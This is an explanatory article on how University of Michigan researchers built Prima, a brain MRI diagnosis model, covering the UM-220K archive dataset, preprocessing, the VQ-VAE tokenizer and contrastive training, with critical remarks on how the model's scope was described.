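# How the University of Michigan trained Prima, a brain MRI model, on 220,000 hospital studies

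## What Prima is and the problem it was built for

Prima is an artificial intelligence model for magnetic resonance imaging (MRI) scans of the brain. It takes in all the series of images from a patient's examination and returns a score for each of 52 diagnoses, including tumors, strokes, hemorrhages, infections and malformations. Todd Hollon, a neurosurgeon at the University of Michigan, leads the laboratory that built it. The group trained Prima on the university hospital's archive of 221,147 examinations and the radiologists' reports on them, and published the work in *Nature Biomedical Engineering* on 6 February 2026.

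*Learning neuroimaging models from health system-scale data* (Lyu, Harake and colleagues, 2025) describes Prima as a foundation model, meaning a model trained once on broad data and then adapted to many tasks. Prima's main task is diagnosis. The researchers also trained small add-on networks to sort scans by urgency and suggest which kind of specialist should see the patient. Prima does not write reports or answer questions about a scan; the researchers leave both to future work.

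### What a brain MRI examination contains

An MRI scanner detects signals from protons, most of them in the body's water. *How Does an MRI Machine Work?*, from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, explains the process. A strong magnetic field lines up many of the protons, a pulse of radio waves tips them out of line, and they give off signals as they settle back. The scanner uses additional magnetic fields, which vary from place to place, to work out where each signal came from. It repeats the cycle many times, and a computer assembles the signals into a three-dimensional image.

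Different scanner settings make different tissues bright or dark. A *sequence* is one three-dimensional series taken with one group of settings, and a *slice* is a single flat image from that series. A *study* is everything acquired in one examination of one patient. A conventional brain study has at least five kinds of contrast, according to *Automated detection of critical findings in multi-parametric brain MRI*, and scanner operators often acquire the same contrast in more than one plane. Studies in the Michigan archive average about 25 sequences and 1,600 slices.

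Patra, Janu and Sahu (2019), in *MR Imaging in Neurocritical Care*, describe what the common MRI sequences are used for. T1 images show anatomy. Swelling, tumors and many other lesions appear bright on T2 images. FLAIR suppresses the signal from the fluid around the brain, which makes subtle white matter damage easier to see. Diffusion-weighted imaging measures the random movement of water molecules and can reveal a stroke within minutes of its onset. Susceptibility-weighted imaging loses signal around blood products, so even tiny bleeds appear as dark spots.

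A radiologist needs these together because one sequence often leaves the diagnosis open. For example, a T1 image taken after an injection of contrast dye may show a bright ring in the brain. *Comparative Analysis of Magnetic Resonance Spectroscopy and Post-contrast Magnetic Resonance Imaging* lists many possible causes, including a bacterial abscess, tuberculosis, a parasite, an aggressive tumor and a healing hemorrhage. The T1 image alone doesn't show whether the ring is an abscess, which needs antimicrobial drugs, or a tumor, which needs cancer therapy. Diffusion imaging helps to tell these two apart. Thick pus at the center of an abscess restricts the movement of water, while Patra and colleagues write that the dead center of a tumor does not. *Research progress in imaging detection of brain metastases* makes the weaker claim that diffusion is usually far more restricted in an abscess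 than in a metastasis.

The reason for the scan also matters. *The effect of clinical information on radiology reporting* (Castillo, Steffens and colleagues, 2020) reviewed experiments in which radiologists read images with more or less knowledge of the patient, and concluded that clinical information improves accuracy. In one experiment with CT scans, 19 of 100 reports changed once the readers saw the original request. But in three of the five cases where the request was wrong, the report became less accurate. Most of this evidence comes from X-rays and CT. Only one of the 21 studies included in the review dealt with MRI alone, and it concerned the neck. In that study, readers who knew only the symptoms never described the abnormality in question, while those who also had a specific clinical question always did.

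The radiologist records their conclusions in a *radiology report*, a free-text document that normally gives the reason for the scan, the technique, the findings and an overall impression. In an example from Lyu and colleagues, the reason is a new headache and the impression is a mass of three by four centimeters. Radiologists write a report for every scan as part of routine care, so a hospital's archive already contains an expert description of each scan.

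### Why whole studies are hard for a model

A brain MRI study is a collection of volumes whose number and type vary from patient to patient, while much image-recognition software expects a single flat picture. Hospitals scan patients with a suspected pituitary tumor differently from patients with epilepsy. Operators choose among three viewing planes, and the scanner labels the results with terse names such as "AX_T2".

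Researchers have usually coped by narrowing the input. They pick one sequence, convert all the images to a standard size, sometimes remove the skull from them, and train a model for one question. Lyu and colleagues cite models that detect lesions on FLAIR and others that predict dementia from T1 images. *Deep Learning in Large and Multi-Site Structural Brain MR Imaging Datasets* reviews a triage model by Romane Gauriau and colleagues that sorted FLAIR images from more than 10,000 patients into "likely normal" and "likely abnormal". The model performed well on images from several sites, but some conditions with subtle signs were hard to see on FLAIR, and Gauriau's group proposed adding other sequences.

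The narrow approach has some merit, because standardized images allow a simpler model, which may be easier to interpret. Some other work also used more than one sequence. *Automated detection of critical findings in multi-parametric brain MRI*, for instance, applied a system of three-dimensional networks to several contrasts. Prima's advantage is that it accepts whatever combination of sequences a study contains, so the Michigan group could train it on nearly the whole archive without selecting sequences to suit the model.

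### The workload in radiology

The practical motive for Prima was a shortage of people to read brain scans. Lyu and colleagues estimate that about 100 million MRI studies are done worldwide each year, 20% to 30% of them for neurological disease, and argue that demand for brain MRI exceeds the supply of neuroradiologists. At Michigan, the number of archived MRI studies has doubled roughly every six years. *Analyzing Clinical Neuroimaging Data using Artificial Intelligence*, a University of Michigan page for prospective licensees, says global demand is growing at that rate, but Lyu and colleagues report it only for their own archive. The average time from scan to finished report at Michigan rose from about 18 hours in 2012 to more than 2.25 days in 2024, with a minority of very slow cases accounting for most of the waiting. Patients from sparsely populated areas were two to five times as likely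 as city patients to wait seven days, and a weekend appointment doubled the chance of waiting three days or more.

Prima needs less than three seconds per study on one graphics processor. This would not replace the 2.25-day turnaround, which includes the time a radiologist takes to finalize the report. Lyu and colleagues attribute delays to workload, the complexity of the scan, the need for a specialist reader and the general efficiency of the hospital. A quick preliminary diagnosis could move an urgent scan to the front of the queue, but it would shorten the queue only if radiologists worked faster with it, which the Michigan group did not measure.

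### Embeddings, transformers, contrastive learning and AUROC

An *embedding* is a list of numbers that a model uses to represent an image or a text. The individual numbers mean little to a human reader, but after successful training, the distances between embeddings reflect similarities in content. Two studies that show the same kind of tumor have similar embeddings, and the embedding of a healthy brain is further away. A small network that needs little compute can often learn a new task from the embeddings of scans.

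A *transformer* is the type of neural network behind today's language models, and it also works on images. Its input is a set of tokens, which are lists of numbers that each represent one piece of the input, such as part of a word or a small block of a scan. In each layer, the network calculates how much weight to give every other token when updating a given token, then updates it with the weighted mixture. This step, called self-attention, lets the network represent a bright spot in one half of the brain differently depending on what the other half looks like. Because every token is compared with every other, twice as many tokens require about four times as many comparisons. A typical study has 1,600 slices, so the amount of computation required shapes much of Prima's design.

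*Contrastive learning* trains a model on matched and mismatched pairs. Prima uses a version called CLIP, which OpenAI introduced in 2021 for photographs and their captions. Four MRI studies and their four reports, for example, form sixteen possible pairs, of which four are correct. The training adjusts the networks so that the embeddings in the four correct pairs move closer together and those in the other twelve move apart. Nobody has to label the scans, since the hospital's records already show which report belongs to which study. The image network has to learn the features of a scan that distinguish its report from the others. These may be signs of disease or incidental details, such as a scanning protocol that the report mentions.

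*AUROC*, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, measures how well a model's scores separate patients with a condition from patients without it. It equals the chance that a randomly chosen positive case scores higher than a randomly chosen negative one. Guessing gives 50%, and perfect separation gives 100%. Gauriau's triage model had an AUROC of 78%, so it would score an abnormal scan higher than a normal one about 78 times in 100. Prima averaged 92.0% over its 52 diagnoses, but the tasks and patients were different, so the gap between the two figures does not directly measure progress.

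AUROC also doesn't measure the share of patients a model diagnoses correctly, and for rare diseases the difference is large. The Michigan archive has 335 studies with Dandy-Walker malformation, a developmental defect at the back of the brain, or about 0.15% of the total. A test that caught 90% of these cases and wrongly flagged 10% of the other studies would find about 300 true cases in the archive and raise about 22,000 false alarms.

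### From the archive to a diagnosis

Hollon's group first searched the hospital's image archive for head scans that had a report. They divided each sequence into small blocks and trained a compression network, a vector-quantized variational autoencoder (VQ-VAE), to turn each block into a short list of numbers, called a *volume token*. The *sequence transformer* takes a sequence's tokens and name and produces an embedding of that sequence. A second transformer, the *study transformer*, combines the embeddings of all the sequences in a study into a single embedding of the study. The group trained the two transformers jointly, using contrastive learning to align each study with its report, which a language model had first condensed to the main findings. They then froze the transformers' parameters and trained a small classifier to derive the 52 diagnostic scores from the study embedding. In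 the fuller version of Prima, the classifier also receives an embedding of the patient's clinical history and the reason for the scan.

Prima takes MRI volumes and text as input. It is a vision language model, meaning that it relates images to text, and it works in seconds on the stored images of a study after the scanner has produced them. It does not process video, although Fromson, in the university's announcement, *An AI model that can read and diagnose a brain MRI*, defines it as a model that can "simultaneously process video, images and text in real time". Radiology Business' *AI accurately reads brain MRIs in seconds* repeated the phrase and changed "vision language model" to "video language model". Hollon's comparison in the announcement, "ChatGPT for medical imaging", also suggests more than the published system can do, since users cannot hold a conversation with it.

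### Publication, team and funding

Lyu, Harake and colleagues posted the first version of the paper on the preprint server Research Square on 7 February 2025. Their model used the MRI study without the clinical history and had an average AUROC of 90.1%. In the abstract, they called the one-year test "prospective", a word normally reserved for studies that follow patients forward from a plan fixed in advance. They posted a second version on arXiv, another preprint server, on 23 September 2025 and revised it in December. In this version, they added the clinical history, and the average rose to 92.0%. They removed "prospective" from the abstract and described the test in the text as "offline", meaning that they ran Prima on records from routine care, outside the patients' treatment. The journal article, *Learning neuroimaging models from health system-scale data* (2026), kept the 92.0% average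 but replaced "vision language model" with "AI foundation model" in the abstract.

Yiwei Lyu (a doctoral student in computer science), Samir Harake (a data scientist in Hollon's laboratory) and Asadur Chowdury share first authorship. The September preprint has 21 authors, from computer science, neurosurgery, radiology, neurology and computational medicine. Two of them, Anna-Katharina Meissner and Volker Neuschmelting, belong to the neurosurgery department of the University of Cologne, though Fromson places all 21 at Michigan. Funding came from the US National Institutes of Health, the Chan Zuckerberg Initiative, Ian's Friends Foundation, the Zenkel Family Foundation, the Mark Trauner Brain Research Fund, the Frankel Institute for Heart and Brain Health and a University of Michigan award program for precision health. The university's research computing service supplied the machines. In July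 2026, many of the same people published *Health system learning enables generalist neuroimaging models* (Kondepudi, Rao and colleagues, 2026), which introduces a successor called NeuroVFM. It learns from CT as well as MRI and doesn't use the reports when it learns to represent scans.

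## Building the dataset from the hospital's archive

Michigan Medicine, the University of Michigan's health system, stores its scans in a picture archiving and communication system (PACS), the database radiologists use to view images. The software, made by Sectra, has a research interface that accepts searches in SQL, a standard database query language. On 31 May 2023, Hollon's group used this interface to find studies for its training dataset, UM-220K. According to Lyu and colleagues, the query covered all MRIs completed through 30 May 2023 that included the head, brain, orbits (eye sockets), face or neck. It returned 279,908 studies.

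The query date also separates the training data from the test data. Scans from 1 June 2023 onward went into the one-year test, so no study is in both sets, although a patient scanned both before and after that date could be.

### The filters

The group then applied three filters, which removed 58,761 studies, or 21% of the total.

| Reason for removal | Studies removed | Studies left |
|---|---|---|
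| (Result of the query) | | 279,908 |
| No radiology report | 56,502 | 223,406 |
| Fewer than two valid sequences | 1,744 | 221,662 |
| Corrupted metadata | 515 | 221,147 |

Missing reports account for 96% of the exclusions. Prima learns by matching scans to reports, so the main stage of training couldn't use scans that had none. The compression network doesn't need reports and could have learned from these scans too, but the group trained every stage on the filtered dataset. NeuroVFM, the group's later model, learns to represent scans without using reports, so its method would not require this filter.

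Lyu and colleagues don't explain why a fifth of the studies had no report. Some may be scans that patients brought from other hospitals, where the original reports remained. If so, UM-220K has fewer outside scans than the archive, and Prima was trained on fewer examples of other hospitals' equipment and settings than it might have been.

The other two filters removed about 1% of the remaining studies. Lyu and colleagues give no reason for requiring two sequences, but one of Prima's training objectives compares sequences from the same study, which requires at least two. Metadata matters because it includes the sequence names that Prima takes as input.

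UM-220K includes nearly every head and neck study that had a report, because 99% of them passed the other two filters. Nobody went through the archive to choose clear images or typical cases. But the query left out scans of the knee, the heart and most of the rest of the body, and the filters then removed a fifth of what it found. Fromson therefore overstates the coverage in the university's announcement by writing that the team trained Prima on "every MRI" since the hospital digitized its radiology. Lyu and colleagues also overstate it when they write that UM-220K includes all patients treated at or referred to the health system, since it leaves out patients whose only brain scan had no report.

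### Preparing the images

An MRI file stores a sequence as a grid of *voxels*, the three-dimensional equivalent of pixels. Two files can number the voxels along an axis in opposite directions, so the same grid position might be on the left of one patient's head and on the right of another's. The group converted all the sequences to a convention called LPS, in which the three coordinates increase toward the patient's left, the back of the head (posterior) and the top of the head (superior).

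They then rescaled the images to 256 by 256 pixels and converted the slice thickness to 4 millimeters or more. This makes the data much smaller. For example, a sequence of 160 slices, each 1 millimeter thick, becomes 40 slices of 4 millimeters. Many routine sequences already have thick slices and lose little. The loss is greatest for high-resolution sequences, which radiologists use to look for small abnormalities.

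A metastasis 2 millimeters across might appear on two consecutive slices of the original scan. If the conversion averages neighboring slices, the metastasis fills at most half the thickness of the new slice, and its contrast with the surrounding tissue falls by half or more. If the conversion skips slices, the metastasis could disappear. Because radiologists wrote the reports from the original images, some reports in UM-220K may mention findings that are no longer visible in the converted scans Prima received. In those cases, training would push the model to match a description of a finding to an image that doesn't show it.

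We don't know how much accuracy the model loses because of the lower resolution. Lyu and colleagues compared several alternative designs, including models without sequence names and models with a different architecture, but none varied the resolution of the scans. The main reason to accept the lower resolution is that thinner slices produce more tokens, which require more computation.

Lyu and colleagues describe their preprocessing as minimal, and they did omit some common steps, such as removing the skull from the images. In the February 2025 version of the paper, they called the data "unprocessed" and listed resampling, which means converting images to a different grid, among the steps that earlier models needed and Prima did not. But that version's methods section describes converting the images to 256 by 256 pixels and thicker slices, which is a form of resampling. In the September version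 they replaced "unprocessed" with "uncurated", which is closer to what they did, because they standardized the format of the images but did not choose among them by content or quality, apart from removing corrupted files.

### The size of UM-220K

The finished dataset has 221,147 studies from more than 170,000 patients. The studies contain 5.6 million sequences and 362 million slices. The compression network produced 3.2 billion volume tokens from them. Lyu and colleagues call the dataset the largest for MRI.

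| | Total | Average per study |
|---|---|---|
| Sequences | 5.6 million | 25 |
| Slices | 362 million | 1,640 |
| Volume tokens | 3.2 billion | 14,500 |

The average sequence has about 65 slices and 570 tokens. The number of sequences varies widely between studies. A short follow-up scan may need only a few, while a detailed examination before surgery needs many more.

For training, the number of studies and patients matters more than the number of slices, because neighboring slices of one brain look much alike and the 25 sequences of a study all show the same head. Each study has only one report, so the model has 221,147 study-report pairs to learn from. Most of these pairs come from different people, since patients average about 1.3 studies each and at least 70% of them must have exactly one. The rest have two or more, as expected for people with tumors or multiple sclerosis, whose doctors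 order repeated scans to follow the disease.

The archive goes back more than two decades, but the number of stored MRIs doubles about every six years, so roughly half date from the six years before the query. This helps a model meant for use today, because it learned mainly from recent scanners and reporting habits.

### Patients, places and diagnoses

The patients range from infants to people in their late nineties. Most live in Michigan, though the dataset includes scans from medical centers elsewhere in the United States. The 20 busiest imaging centers are in populous parts of the state and areas with higher household incomes, while northern Michigan and the Upper Peninsula are more rural and have fewer medical resources. The group applied the same inclusion criteria to the test year. That year's scans came from machines made by all three major manufacturers, Siemens, Philips and GE.

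The studies cover many scanning protocols, including those for epilepsy, the pituitary gland and blood flow in the brain. Some protocols are rare, which can affect what Prima recognizes. In one case from the group's error analysis, Prima identified a vestibular schwannoma (a tumor on the nerve for balance) on an ordinary T1 image taken after contrast dye, but missed the same tumor on a specialized sequence for the inner ear. Lyu and colleagues attribute the error partly to the small number of such sequences in UM-220K and partly to the poor contrast between the tumor and the brain in that image.

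About 40% of the training studies show no significant abnormality. The other 130,000 or so show at least one, and many patients have several. The 52 diagnoses, which the language model GPT-4 extracted from the reports, fall into 15 groups. Adult tumors, pediatric tumors, hemorrhages, strokes and malformed blood vessels each have their own group. Others cover infection, inflammation, injury, cysts and developmental disorders. Some of the 52 are not diseases. "Craniotomy", "resection cavity" and "catheter" are traces of earlier surgery, and "midline shift" means that something has pushed the brain to one side.

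This mix reflects Michigan Medicine's role as a tertiary center, to which other doctors refer difficult cases. Lyu and colleagues aimed for a dataset representative of such centers. Rare tumors and patients who have had brain surgery are probably more common there than in a small community hospital. This helps with training, because a model needs enough examples of a disease to learn to recognize it. However, the proportions in UM-220K are a poor guide to how often each disease would appear elsewhere.

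The dataset's patients are more varied than its institutions. The scans come from many sites, but one health system supplied all of them, and its radiologists share protocols and probably habits of phrasing. For instance, the sample report that Lyu and colleagues print gives the technique as the local "UM Brain Tumor Protocol". The archive's size doesn't show whether a model trained on it works as well at an unrelated hospital.

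### The hospital as a "data engine"

Lyu and colleagues call the health system a "data engine" and compare its records with the captioned internet images that OpenAI used to train CLIP. The hospital's records have the advantage that trained specialists wrote the text, describing each image as accurately as possible because a patient's treatment depended on it.

Even at only ten minutes per study, writing new descriptions for all 221,147 studies would take a radiologist almost 37,000 hours, or about 18 years of full-time work. Michigan had already paid for this work as part of patient care. The archive also keeps growing. The test year alone produced about 29,400 studies that met the same criteria, equal to 13% of UM-220K. The Michigan group found that Prima improved with more training data.

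Lyu and colleagues open their main text with the claim that health systems are powerful data engines. One of the two works they cite for it is an earlier study from New York University, *Health system-scale language models are all-purpose prediction engines*, which Lavender Yao Jiang, Xujin Chris Liu and colleagues published in *Nature* in 2023. The team trained a language model, NYUTron, on clinical notes from the university's hospitals, then adapted it to predict outcomes such as whether a patient would die in the hospital, how long the patient would stay and whether an insurer would refuse to pay.

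NYUTron and Prima were both trained as general models on a hospital's routine records, then adapted to particular tasks with a smaller amount of further training. Both papers' titles use the phrase "health system-scale". The main difference is that NYUTron learned from text alone, by predicting missing words in the notes, while Prima's training required each scan together with its report.

Routine records also have weaknesses as training material. A report gives one radiologist's reading, which usually isn't confirmed later by a biopsy or the course of the disease. Lyu and colleagues cite studies that put the diagnostic accuracy of expert neuroradiologists at more than 94%. If the rate at Michigan is similar, thousands of the reports could contain errors that the training treats as correct. Radiologists also leave out findings they consider unimportant for the question at hand, so a scan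 may show findings that its report doesn't mention. With so many examples, random errors may largely cancel out, but the model could learn errors that many radiologists share.

### Why such data is not on the internet

The public internet has billions of captioned photographs but very few complete clinical MRI studies with reports, partly because a head scan can identify the patient. According to AZoLifeSciences' *Hospital-Trained AI Outperforms GPT-5 At Reading Brain Scans* (2026), a news report on NeuroVFM, the public datasets behind many AI models largely exclude CT and MRI scans because the images often contain recognizable facial features. A brain MRI usually records the surface of the face, which software can reconstruct in three dimensions, so deleting the patient's name from the file is not enough to make the scan anonymous.

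The other reason is privacy law. The US Health Insurance Portability and Accountability Act (HIPAA) restricts how hospitals may use and disclose health information that identifies a patient. Reports are sensitive too, since they can include dates, previous operations and other illnesses. To publish 221,147 studies, a hospital would have to remove identifying details from both the images and the text, and even a small failure rate would expose many people.

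Lyu and colleagues tested Prima on several brain MRI collections that are available to researchers. ABIDE focuses on autism, ADNI and OASIS on dementia, and BraTS on brain tumors. ABIDE also has only one sequence per study. These collections are useful for comparing models on a specific task, but they don't contain the range of diseases and sequences that a hospital handles in an ordinary week.

### Ethics approval and data security

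The University of Michigan's institutional review board, which oversees research involving people, approved the project, including the use of both the archived scans and those from the test year. Doctors had ordered all the scans for patient care, so no patient had an extra scan for Prima. The paper's ethics statement does not mention individual consent, which American review boards can waive for research on existing records.

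The group copied the studies to a HIPAA-compliant server on Armis2, one of the university's computing clusters, and trained Prima on the same cluster. They also used two commercial OpenAI models to process the reports, GPT-3.5 to condense them and GPT-4 to extract the diagnoses. Lyu and colleagues say they used HIPAA-compliant versions of both.

### What the group has released

Lyu and colleagues state that the code for training and running Prima is on the software-sharing website GitHub under the MIT license. By May 2026, the GitHub page of Hollon's group, the Machine Learning in Neurosurgery (MLiNS) Laboratory, listed a public repository called Prima. The University of Michigan also lists Prima as open-source software in its catalog of inventions. The group has a demonstration website with example scans, Prima's predictions and markings of the regions that influenced those predictions.

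It is less clear whether the trained model has been released. In the preprint, Lyu and colleagues write that its parameters, also called weights, "will be publicly available for investigational use only under an MIT license". The repository is listed on the GitHub page, but that doesn't establish that it contains the weights. The terms are also hard to reconcile, because the standard MIT license lets anyone use and sell the software, while "investigational use only" would rule out routine patient care.

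The scans are not public. Lyu and colleagues cite the conditions of the ethics approval as the reason and say that data use agreements govern any sharing between medical centers. Other investigators can ask Hollon for access under a similar agreement. The university would check each request against its intellectual property and patient privacy policies, and would allow only non-commercial academic research.

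If another hospital had Prima's weights, it could test the model on its own patients without seeing Michigan's patient data. If it had only the code, it would have to train a new model on its own archive, which would show whether the method works elsewhere but not whether Prima does. Neither the weights nor the code would let outsiders examine UM-220K. They would need access to Michigan's hospital records to find out what was in the 56,502 studies without reports, or how often the reports were wrong.

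## Compressing three-dimensional scans into tokens

Transformers for images usually divide a picture into squares of 8 by 8 or 16 by 16 pixels and treat each square as a token. This takes much more computation in three dimensions. A volume of 256 by 256 by 256 voxels contains 32,768 blocks of 8 by 8 by 8. Each layer of self-attention would make more than a billion comparisons for one sequence, and a study has about 25 sequences.

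Thicker slices reduce the number of tokens needed to cover a scan. After the Michigan group's preprocessing, a typical sequence might have 40 slices of 256 by 256 pixels. Blocks of 8 by 8 by 8 would divide it into 5,120 tokens, but the group used blocks of 32 by 32 pixels and 4 slices, which produce 640. With an eighth as many tokens, self-attention makes one sixty-fourth as many comparisons.

However, each of the larger blocks contains 4,096 voxels instead of 512, so Lyu and colleagues compressed them with the VQ-VAE. They took the idea partly from latent diffusion models, which generate images by working on the compressed output of a pretrained network instead of on pixels.

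### From 4,096 voxels to 256 numbers

If an image is 24 centimeters wide and its slices are 4 millimeters thick, one block covers about 3 by 3 by 1.6 centimeters of the head. When a sequence doesn't divide evenly into blocks, the group fills the gap with zeros.

The VQ-VAE has an encoder, a codebook and a decoder. The encoder is a three-dimensional convolutional network, which slides small filters over the block and calculates how well each one matches the pattern at each position. Because the filters extend across slices, they can detect a blood vessel or the edge of a tumor that continues from one slice to the next.

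The encoder reduces the block from 4,096 numbers to 256, a sixteenth as many. They are arranged in a grid of 8 by 8 by 2 positions, with two numbers at each position. Each pair represents a region of 4 by 4 by 2 voxels, although voxels just outside the region can also influence the pair.

| | One block | A sequence of 40 slices |
|---|---|---|
| Voxels | 4,096 | 2,621,440 |
| Volume tokens | 1 | 640 |
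| Numbers after compression | 256 | 163,840 |

The 640 blocks form an 8 by 8 by 10 grid. Sequences in UM-220K average about 570 tokens, which is close to 640, but they vary in length, and Lyu's group doesn't say whether the average includes blocks of empty background.

The token count is lower because the blocks are larger, not because of the VQ-VAE. An ordinary vision transformer could also convert each block of 4,096 voxels to a token, using a single layer of weights trained with the rest of the model. The group trained the VQ-VAE before the rest of the model, so they could compress the whole archive once and save the results.

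### The codebook

The codebook is a list of 8,192 reference vectors, called codewords, which the network learns during training. The VQ-VAE replaces the encoder's output with the nearest codeword:

$$z_q(x) = e_k, \qquad k = \arg\min_j \lVert z_e(x) - e_j \rVert_2$$

Here *x* is the block, *z<sub>e</sub>(x)* is the encoder's output, *e<sub>j</sub>* is the *j*th codeword, and the double bars denote straight-line distance. Suppose the encoder produces (0.9, 0.2) and the codebook contains (1, 0) and (0, 1). The distances are about 0.22 and 1.20, so the network selects (1, 0). The decoder, another three-dimensional convolutional network, then tries to reconstruct the original voxels from the selected codewords.

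Lyu and colleagues chose a codebook because the same anatomical structures and signs of disease recur in many patients.

Read literally, their formula replaces all 256 numbers with a single codeword. The decoder could then produce only 8,192 different blocks, and on average about 390,000 of the 3.2 billion blocks in the dataset would share each reconstruction. The reconstructions in the paper seem too detailed for that. The usual practice is to look up a codeword for each position in the grid, as in *CLIP-GEN* (2022), a paper on generating images from text. The Michigan group probably did the same, which would give each block 128 codewords of two numbers each and allow far more combinations.

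### How the compressor learns

The group trained the VQ-VAE to reproduce its input. Its reconstruction loss is L1, which is based on the absolute difference between each original voxel and the reconstructed one. Lyu and colleagues also report a quantization loss but don't write out the full formula. In the standard method, which van den Oord, Vinyals and Kavukcuoglu (2017) introduced in *Neural Discrete Representation Learning*, the loss has three parts. With L1 reconstruction, it is:

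$$L = \lVert x - \hat{x} \rVert_1 + \lVert \mathrm{sg}[z_e] - z_q \rVert_2^2 + \beta \lVert z_e - \mathrm{sg}[z_q] \rVert_2^2$$

The reconstructed block is *x̂*. The symbol "sg" means stop-gradient, an instruction to treat the value in brackets as a constant when calculating how to adjust the network.

- **Reconstruction loss** trains the encoder and the decoder to reproduce the voxels.
- **Codebook loss** moves the chosen codeword toward the encoder's output. In the example above, (1, 0) would move slightly toward (0.9, 0.2). Over many blocks, each codeword comes to summarize a cluster of similar outputs.
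- **Commitment loss** moves the encoder's output toward the chosen codeword, with a strength set by *β*. Without it, the encoder's outputs can grow without limit and training can fail, according to *Unsupervised speech representation learning using WaveNet autoencoders* (2019).

Training a neural network involves calculating how a small change in each parameter would affect the error. A small change in the encoder's output usually leaves the choice of codeword the same, so this calculation gives the encoder no useful signal. Van den Oord and colleagues therefore copy the signal from the decoder's input directly to the encoder's output, as if the lookup had not happened. The encoder can then learn from reconstruction errors, but the copied signal bypasses the codewords, so the codebook needs its own loss to train them.

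### Which vector becomes the token

The transformer probably receives the encoder's continuous output rather than the quantized version made of codewords, though the paper alone doesn't confirm this. Either could serve as input, since both consist of 256 numbers. Lyu and colleagues write that the encoder's output "serves as the input to the vision model". In their pseudocode, a simplified outline of the program, the function that supplies the transformer also has the same name and description as the encoder. But they also use phrases such as "VQVAE-encoded tokens", which could mean either version.

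The choice may make little practical difference. If the network looks up each pair of numbers separately, all 8,192 codewords lie in a two-dimensional plane. A 90 by 90 grid has about as many points, so most outputs could have a codeword nearby.

If the transformer receives the continuous output, the codebook affects Prima only through the encoder's training. Quantization limits how much information can pass from the encoder to the decoder, so the encoder has to learn a compact description of each block. Once the encoder is trained, Prima would not need the codebook or the decoder to process a scan.

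### Random axis permutation

Hospitals acquire brain MRI sequences in three planes. Axial slices are horizontal, coronal slices run from ear to ear, and sagittal slices run from front to back. The short side of a block, 4 voxels long, is perpendicular to the slices, so its direction in the head depends on the plane. If an encoder were trained only on axial blocks, a sagittal scan would give it the same anatomy in an arrangement that was not in its training data.

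Models that accept only one kind of sequence can largely avoid this problem. Li, Kim and colleagues (2026) note in *Modality-Aware and Anatomical Vector-Quantized Autoencoding for Multimodal Brain MRI* that most existing networks of this type for the brain focus on T1 images. Prima's single tokenizer has to handle every contrast and plane in the archive.

The Michigan group therefore shuffled the axes of the blocks during training. For each small batch of images, the published pseudocode does the following:

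1. Divide the images into blocks and sort the blocks by which axis is the short one.
2. Pick one of these groups at random, so that all the blocks in the batch have the same shape.
3. Put the three axes in a random order, out of six possible orders.
4. Pass the blocks through the VQ-VAE and update it according to the loss.

This procedure reorders a volume's axes but doesn't reverse them, so it covers only six of the 48 orientations possible when each axis can point either way. This probably matters little for Prima, because the preprocessing has already made the axes of every sequence point in the same directions.

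Lyu and colleagues write that the shuffling makes the encoder "invariant" to plane and orientation, but the paper's examples show only nearly equivalent codes. A strictly invariant encoder would give a block the same code however it was turned. The decoder would then return the same image for every orientation, but this network reconstructs each block in the orientation in which it received it. Shuffling also can't restore detail that the scanner never recorded. An axial scan with thick slices has little vertical detail, while a sagittal scan of the same brain may have plenty.

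The group trained the tokenizer with and without the shuffling and found that shuffling lowered the reconstruction loss and gave better images. They also tried several codebook sizes. Larger codebooks reduced overfitting (good results on the training data that don't carry over to new data) and improved reconstruction, and the group chose 8,192 codewords as a compromise between quality and computation. Both experiments measured how well the tokenizer compressed and reproduced images, but didn't test whether a better tokenizer led to better diagnoses.

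### Removing the background and saving the tokens

Much of an MRI volume is air. In an axial image 24 centimeters wide, a head that measures 15 by 19 centimeters fills only about 40% of the square. The group filtered out background blocks by pixel intensity, which further reduces the number of tokens the transformer has to compare. Many blocks at the edge of the head would remain because they contain some tissue.

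A brightness filter could discard dark tissue as well as air. Most dark lesions are much smaller than a block, so the brighter tissue around them should usually keep the block above the threshold. But Prima had trouble with dark findings. In one case from the error analysis, it recognized bleeding around the brain on a T1 image but struggled with the same blood on a T2* image, where blood appears dark. Lyu and colleagues attribute this to computer vision's general difficulty with dark objects and don't examine whether the filter or the compression contributed.

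After training the VQ-VAE, the group froze it and saved the volume tokens, so the transformers could later train on them repeatedly without the encoder running again. The 3.2 billion tokens contain about 820 billion numbers. At two bytes per number, they would take up 1.6 terabytes, compared with 26 terabytes for the same blocks uncompressed.

The disadvantage is that the tokenizer can't learn from the reports. Radiologists might often mention a faint sign that the encoder discards because it contributes little to the reconstruction. The contrastive training would still reward the transformers for detecting the sign, but they couldn't recover it from the saved tokens. Saving the tokens also rules out some ways of varying the training images, such as changing their contrast. The group mostly varied the images by dropping tokens or whole sequences instead.

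### What the compression could erase

The tokenizer's reconstruction loss gives a voxel in a tumor the same weight as one in healthy tissue or the scalp, so it doesn't measure diagnostic value. Lyu and colleagues nonetheless describe the tokenizer as removing uninformative detail while preserving diagnostic features.

A metastasis 2 millimeters across might cover four voxels in the converted scan, or 0.1% of a block. If it is brighter than its surroundings by half the full intensity range, a decoder that erased it would increase the block's average error by only 0.05% of that range. An error of 1% in every voxel would increase the average about 20 times as much, so training only weakly penalizes the loss of one tiny lesion.

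The tokenizer may still preserve small lesions, since it keeps two numbers for every 32 voxels, which leaves some room to record a bright spot. Small blood vessels also look like bright dots on many scans taken after contrast dye, so the network was trained on many similar patterns. Faint or rare abnormalities may be more likely to be lost than bright ones.

The paper's evidence consists of loss curves and example images covering several kinds of sequence, orientation and disease. Lyu and colleagues call the reconstructions high-quality. When they compared blocks before and after shuffling the axes, they found the results "perceptually equivalent", though maps of the differences showed subtle discrepancies. They don't report how often lesions of a given size survive compression. Radiologists could test this directly by looking for known small lesions in the original and reconstructed scans.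 To detect any loss from the earlier conversion to thicker slices, the test would need to use the scans as they came from the scanner.

If a lesion is visible in the decoder's image, the encoder's output must have contained information about it, because the decoder has no other source for that patient. But a lesion missing from the reconstruction might still have left a trace in the continuous numbers that the transformer probably receives.

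The same laboratory later built HLIP, a model without a VQ-VAE, described in *Towards Scalable Language-Image Pre-training for 3D Medical Imaging* (Zhao, Lyu and colleagues, 2025). HLIP takes blocks of 8 by 16 by 16 voxels directly and learns to represent them during contrastive training. It reduces computation by limiting most of its attention layers to one MRI sequence at a time. Training on about 220,000 Michigan MRI studies took roughly a day on eight graphics processors, so training on whole studies can be practical without a separate compressor.

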